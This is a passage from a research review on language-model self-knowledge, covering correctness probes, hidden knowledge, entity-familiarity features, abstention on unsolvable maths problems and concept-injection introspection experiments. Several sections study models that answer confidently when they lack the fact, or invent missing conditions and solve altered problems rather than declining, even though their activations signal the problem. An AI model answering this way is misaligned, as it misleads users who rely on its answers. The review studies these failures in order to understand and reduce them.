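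As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers, such as whether the model's answer will be right. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one of the simplest kinds. They ran a model on trivia questions, recorded its activations at the last token of each question and marked its answers. They then averaged the activations separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, and scored each new question by

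$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert} \qquad\qquad w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations for the new question, and *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means the activations lie closer to the average for right answers. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The averages differ only in the first number, where the midpoint is 2, so a question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and the probe predicts a right answer.

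If a probe can predict correctness on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness, but the network does not necessarily use it. The information may also concern the question rather than the model. Ashuach and colleagues cite Seo and colleagues (2025), who traced much of the accuracy of such probes to superficial patterns in the questions.

Cencerrado and colleagues checked for this with classifiers that used only a numerical summary of each question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. On new trivia questions, one of these classifiers did slightly better than the probe. But when the researchers tested the probe and the classifiers on other subjects without retraining them, the probe beat both the text classifiers and the model's stated confidence. Its lead in AUROC was 0.05 to 0.18 on questions about which country a city is in, and 0.10 to 0.22 on questions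 about the birth years of notable people. The activations therefore contain information that transfers between factual subjects and that the text classifiers did not capture.

Ashuach and colleagues made a stricter comparison, with other language models' activations, and found only a small model-specific advantage, limited to factual questions. That advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which would make sense if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact.

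A probe can also miss information that is present. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tried to predict the success of gpt-oss-20B at its high reasoning setting from activations recorded before it began its reply. In one test, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, had an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network reading the same kind of activations reached 0.76. If reasoning models store the signal in a more complicated form, a study that uses only linear probes could wrongly report a loss of self-knowledge.

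### Probes compared with expressed confidence

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes with token probabilities and P(True), two signals that need no access to activations. They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after post-training, on ten datasets. The table gives AUROCs for the post-trained models, using the best-performing version of token probability and of P(True) in each row.

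| Model | Questions | Token probability | P(True) | Probe at end of question | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Maths | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The probe did best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. At the end of the question, before the model had produced anything, the probe was about as good as token probability on trivia and much worse for Llama on maths. On trivia, the best probe beat the best expressed signal by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. Some of that gap arises because the probe, unlike the other signals, was trained on marked answers.

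Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset lost most of its advantage when tested on another. It then rarely did better than token probability, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness rather than one general signal. Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar limit. Their trivia probe also worked on questions about cities and birth years but worked poorly on school maths problems. These results support Yona and colleagues' doubt that better probes will uncover a single representation of truth.

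Some errors are also harder to detect from a model's activations than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of answering. The probes recognised questions on which the model scattered its guesses over more than ten answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept repeating one wrong answer. According to Ashuach and colleagues, Chi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's activations look the same when it retrieves the wrong fact as when it answers correctly. If that holds generally, probes could not detect many of the near-misses that remain as a model learns.

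There is little evidence on the effect of model size. Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models from 7B to 70B and found the strongest and most consistent signal in the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. Only its probe had a sizeable advantage on questions about Olympic medals, and good probes took fewer examples to train on larger models. But they tested only one model of that size, and it differed from the smaller Llama in version and post-training. Tamoyan and colleagues compared more sizes within one family and found little gain after 1.4B parameters, although their probe had the easier task of detecting some trace of a fact.

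Probes can also show that information survives when expressed confidence gets worse, as they did for Llama after Zhang and colleagues' accuracy training.

### Facts a model holds but does not produce

A network may also contain facts that it fails to state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge, and measure it by ranking possible answers to the same question:

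$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

The score can come from a probe or from something the model expresses, such as token probability or P(True). If the probe gives a higher *K* than any expressed signal, the model has hidden knowledge.

One question in the study asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The six candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and its token probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. P(True) ranked five correctly but gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 98%. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

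Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. In all three models they tested, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than the best expressed signal. The average relative improvement was 40%, which would raise a score of 50% to 70%. The improvement was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, so behaviour understates some models' knowledge far more than others'.

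For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck. If the model produced only five different wrong answers to a question, a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in six.

Using the probe to pick from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy modestly, from 21% to 24%, because the probe can choose only among answers the model produces. Accuracy reached 32% when Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the samples wherever it was missing.

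Hidden knowledge is different from self-knowledge, because *K* compares answers to the same question, while AUROC also compares answers across questions. Suppose a probe scores the right answer 0.3 and the wrong one 0.2 on one question, and 0.9 and 0.8 on another. It ranks the right answer higher on both questions, so *K* is 1. But the wrong answer at 0.8 outranks the right answer at 0.3, so the AUROC over all four answers is 0.75. The reverse can also happen because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, recognising that an answer is wrong does not require knowing the right one.

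These results show that a model can hold more facts than its accuracy reflects, which complicates any comparison between knowledge and self-knowledge. The experiments covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the share of facts that accuracy misses grows or shrinks with size.

### How a familiar name can lead to a wrong answer

Probes identify information in a network but don't show what the network does with it. Researchers can find out by changing the activations and observing the effect. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept.

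Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the middle layers, they found some features that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, an "unknown" feature responded to the invented song "Turquoise Submarine", while a "known" feature responded to "Yellow Submarine".

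Changing these features changed whether the model answered. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost every one of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could even decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the weights, the model declined far less often. Without changes, the model declined a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

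The "unknown" feature also affected recall by reducing attention to the name in later parts of the network that normally extract facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features with tools trained on the model before post-training, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

A 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread traced more of the mechanism. It works roughly as follows:

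1. When a user asks anything, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active by default, which pushes the model towards declining.
2. An unfamiliar name leaves these features active. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person.
3. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Asked the same about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball".
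4. If the name is familiar but the fact is missing, the name may still suppress the refusal, and the model gives a plausible wrong answer.

An example of the last step involves Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. When asked to name one of Karpathy's papers, the model gave a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

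Conversely, activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic's researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

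### What this could mean for a growing model

If familiarity with a name controls whether a model answers, learning more facts could make its self-knowledge worse. This is an inference, because neither study followed the mechanism as a model learned more. Suppose two models are each asked for the birth years of 1,000 people. Both answer whenever they recognise the name, both know the year for 60% of the names they recognise, and both would be wrong about all the others.

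| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Names recognised | 100 | 400 |
| Right | 60 | 240 |
| Wrong | 40 | 160 |
| Declined | 900 | 600 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 4% | 21% |
| AUROC of the decision to answer | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The larger model knows four times as many birth years, but it also makes four times as many errors, and whether it answers is a less reliable sign of whether it knows the year. This result depends on how many facts it learns about each name. If it knew the year for 360 of its 400 familiar names, it would make only 40 errors, and the AUROC would be 0.97.

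Li found that models recalled the names of the best-known places and institutions more often than their opening or founding years, which suggests that a model's knowledge of facts can lag behind its knowledge of names. However, a larger model need not rely on familiarity alone. It could learn separate signals for separate facts, or answer only when the "known answer" features are as active as they were for Jordan.

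Ferrando and colleagues found one candidate for a more specific signal, a feature in an earlier 2B Gemma chat model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, and a similar one appeared in Gemma 2 9B. They also found that the name features had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model. Larger models may depend less on a single feature, or the tools may capture less of what happens in them. Tracing the same circuit in models of several sizes from one family could help distinguish between these explanations.

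### Unsolvable problems

Reasoning models may also hold information that they fail to act on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems that lacked key information or contained unrealistic conditions. The researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but the models usually either made up what was missing and solved the altered problem, or kept reasoning until they ran out of space.

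Liu and colleagues trained probes on activations from language models' reasoning to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. The models themselves declined between 17% and 54% of the unsolvable problems.

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning in failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had reached the length limit, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at least once. This is weaker evidence than the probes, because a long attempt can be interrupted many times and one "I don't know" could be chance. When asked to explain why the problem was unsolvable, the models often did so correctly, but by then they had been told that it was unsolvable.

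A reasoning model often writes that a condition seems to be missing, and a probe can detect the effect of those words. The probes therefore don't show that the network had reached a conclusion it hadn't written down. Liu and colleagues could still use the information, monitoring the activations for signs that a problem was unsolvable and then steering the model towards declining.

| Model | Unsolvable problems declined, before | After | Solvable problems right, before | After |
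|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

Before the intervention, the larger model in each Qwen pair declined more of the unsolvable problems. Afterwards, the gap between the two R1-Distill-Qwen models almost disappeared. Much of the apparent improvement with size may therefore have been in acting on the information rather than having it.

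Liu and colleagues found that the models had less confidence in "I don't know" when they failed to decline, which could mean a weaker signal or a threshold set too high. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, offers three possible explanations for such gaps, including that human feedback may teach models to prefer any answer to none and that training text contains few examples of people saying "I don't know". The experiment with maths problems tested neither explanation. Like the AbstentionBench questions with missing details, it concerns flaws in a question rather than the limits of a model's memory.

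### Inserting a concept and asking about it

In all of these studies, researchers infer what a network holds and compare it with the model's answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead put known content into the network and asked the model whether it noticed. To represent a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when it was asked to talk about dust, then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey added the difference to one layer's activations while the model answered an unrelated prompt. In that prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

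A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The required order excludes cases where a model notices that it keeps writing about dust, for example, and infers the reason. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor the other released models claimed to detect one. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the normal answer is "no", and the injection did not make the model say "yes" more often.

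The model's ability to notice an injected concept depended heavily on the set-up. It often missed weak injections, and strong ones could make its output incoherent. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Of the nine Claude models that Lindsey tested, the two most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best. Among the other seven, performance was not closely related to capability. Models that had only been pretrained showed no ability to tell injections from ordinary trials. Versions with different post-training, designed to reduce refusals, sometimes did better than the released versions and sometimes reported injections that had not happened. The results are consistent with introspection improving with general ability, but they show at least as clearly that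 post-training matters.

### How models detect an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined the effect in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, with 500 concepts. It found a two-stage circuit. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "no". The circuit resembles the one for familiar names, where a default response also holds unless suppressed. Naming the concept relies on largely separate parts of the network, so a model can report that something is there without identifying it.

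The researchers also tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of its training. The pretrained model often claimed to detect injections that had not happened, and training on example answers did not fix this. The model could tell whether an injection had happened only after DPO, which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. To check the cause, the researchers repeated the training under different conditions. The table shows how much more often the model reported an injection when there was one than when there was none.

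| Further training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14 |
| DPO without the stage of example answers | +8 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +1 |
| Training on the better responses only | −14 |

Training the models to prefer one response over another was enough to produce some of the ability. No single subject in the preference data was necessary, so the models did not need examples about introspection.

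Other parts of post-training hide the model's ability to detect injected concepts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusals, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7%. Adding a single small trained adjustment to the activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false reports. A low score in the normal test is therefore a poor measure of what the network could report. The larger Qwen3 235B detected more injections than Gemma, but the two models come from different developers, so this is weak evidence that detection improves with size.

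### Why detecting a concept is different from knowing one's facts

An injected concept adds activity to the network that doesn't fit the conversation. But when a fact is missing, the network may fill the gap with a plausible answer by the same process that produces correct ones. A detector of unusual activity might therefore have missed the error when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with the wrong paper.

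A report in an injection test is right if it matches the network's activity, while a report about factual knowledge is right only if the answer is true. The self-predictions of Binder and colleagues' models were like injection reports in this respect, since a model could correctly predict its own answer even when that answer was false.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread beforehand. The model was checking the word against its earlier activity. This kind of check can help show whether an answer is the model's own, but not whether it is correct.

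A model's ability to read its own activity could still help it with factual questions if that activity contains a sign of how well it learned a fact, as the probe studies suggest. Testing this would require measuring both abilities in the same models, for example by checking whether the training that raised Gemma's detection of injected concepts also raises its AUROC on trivia. Neither Lindsey nor *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports such a test.
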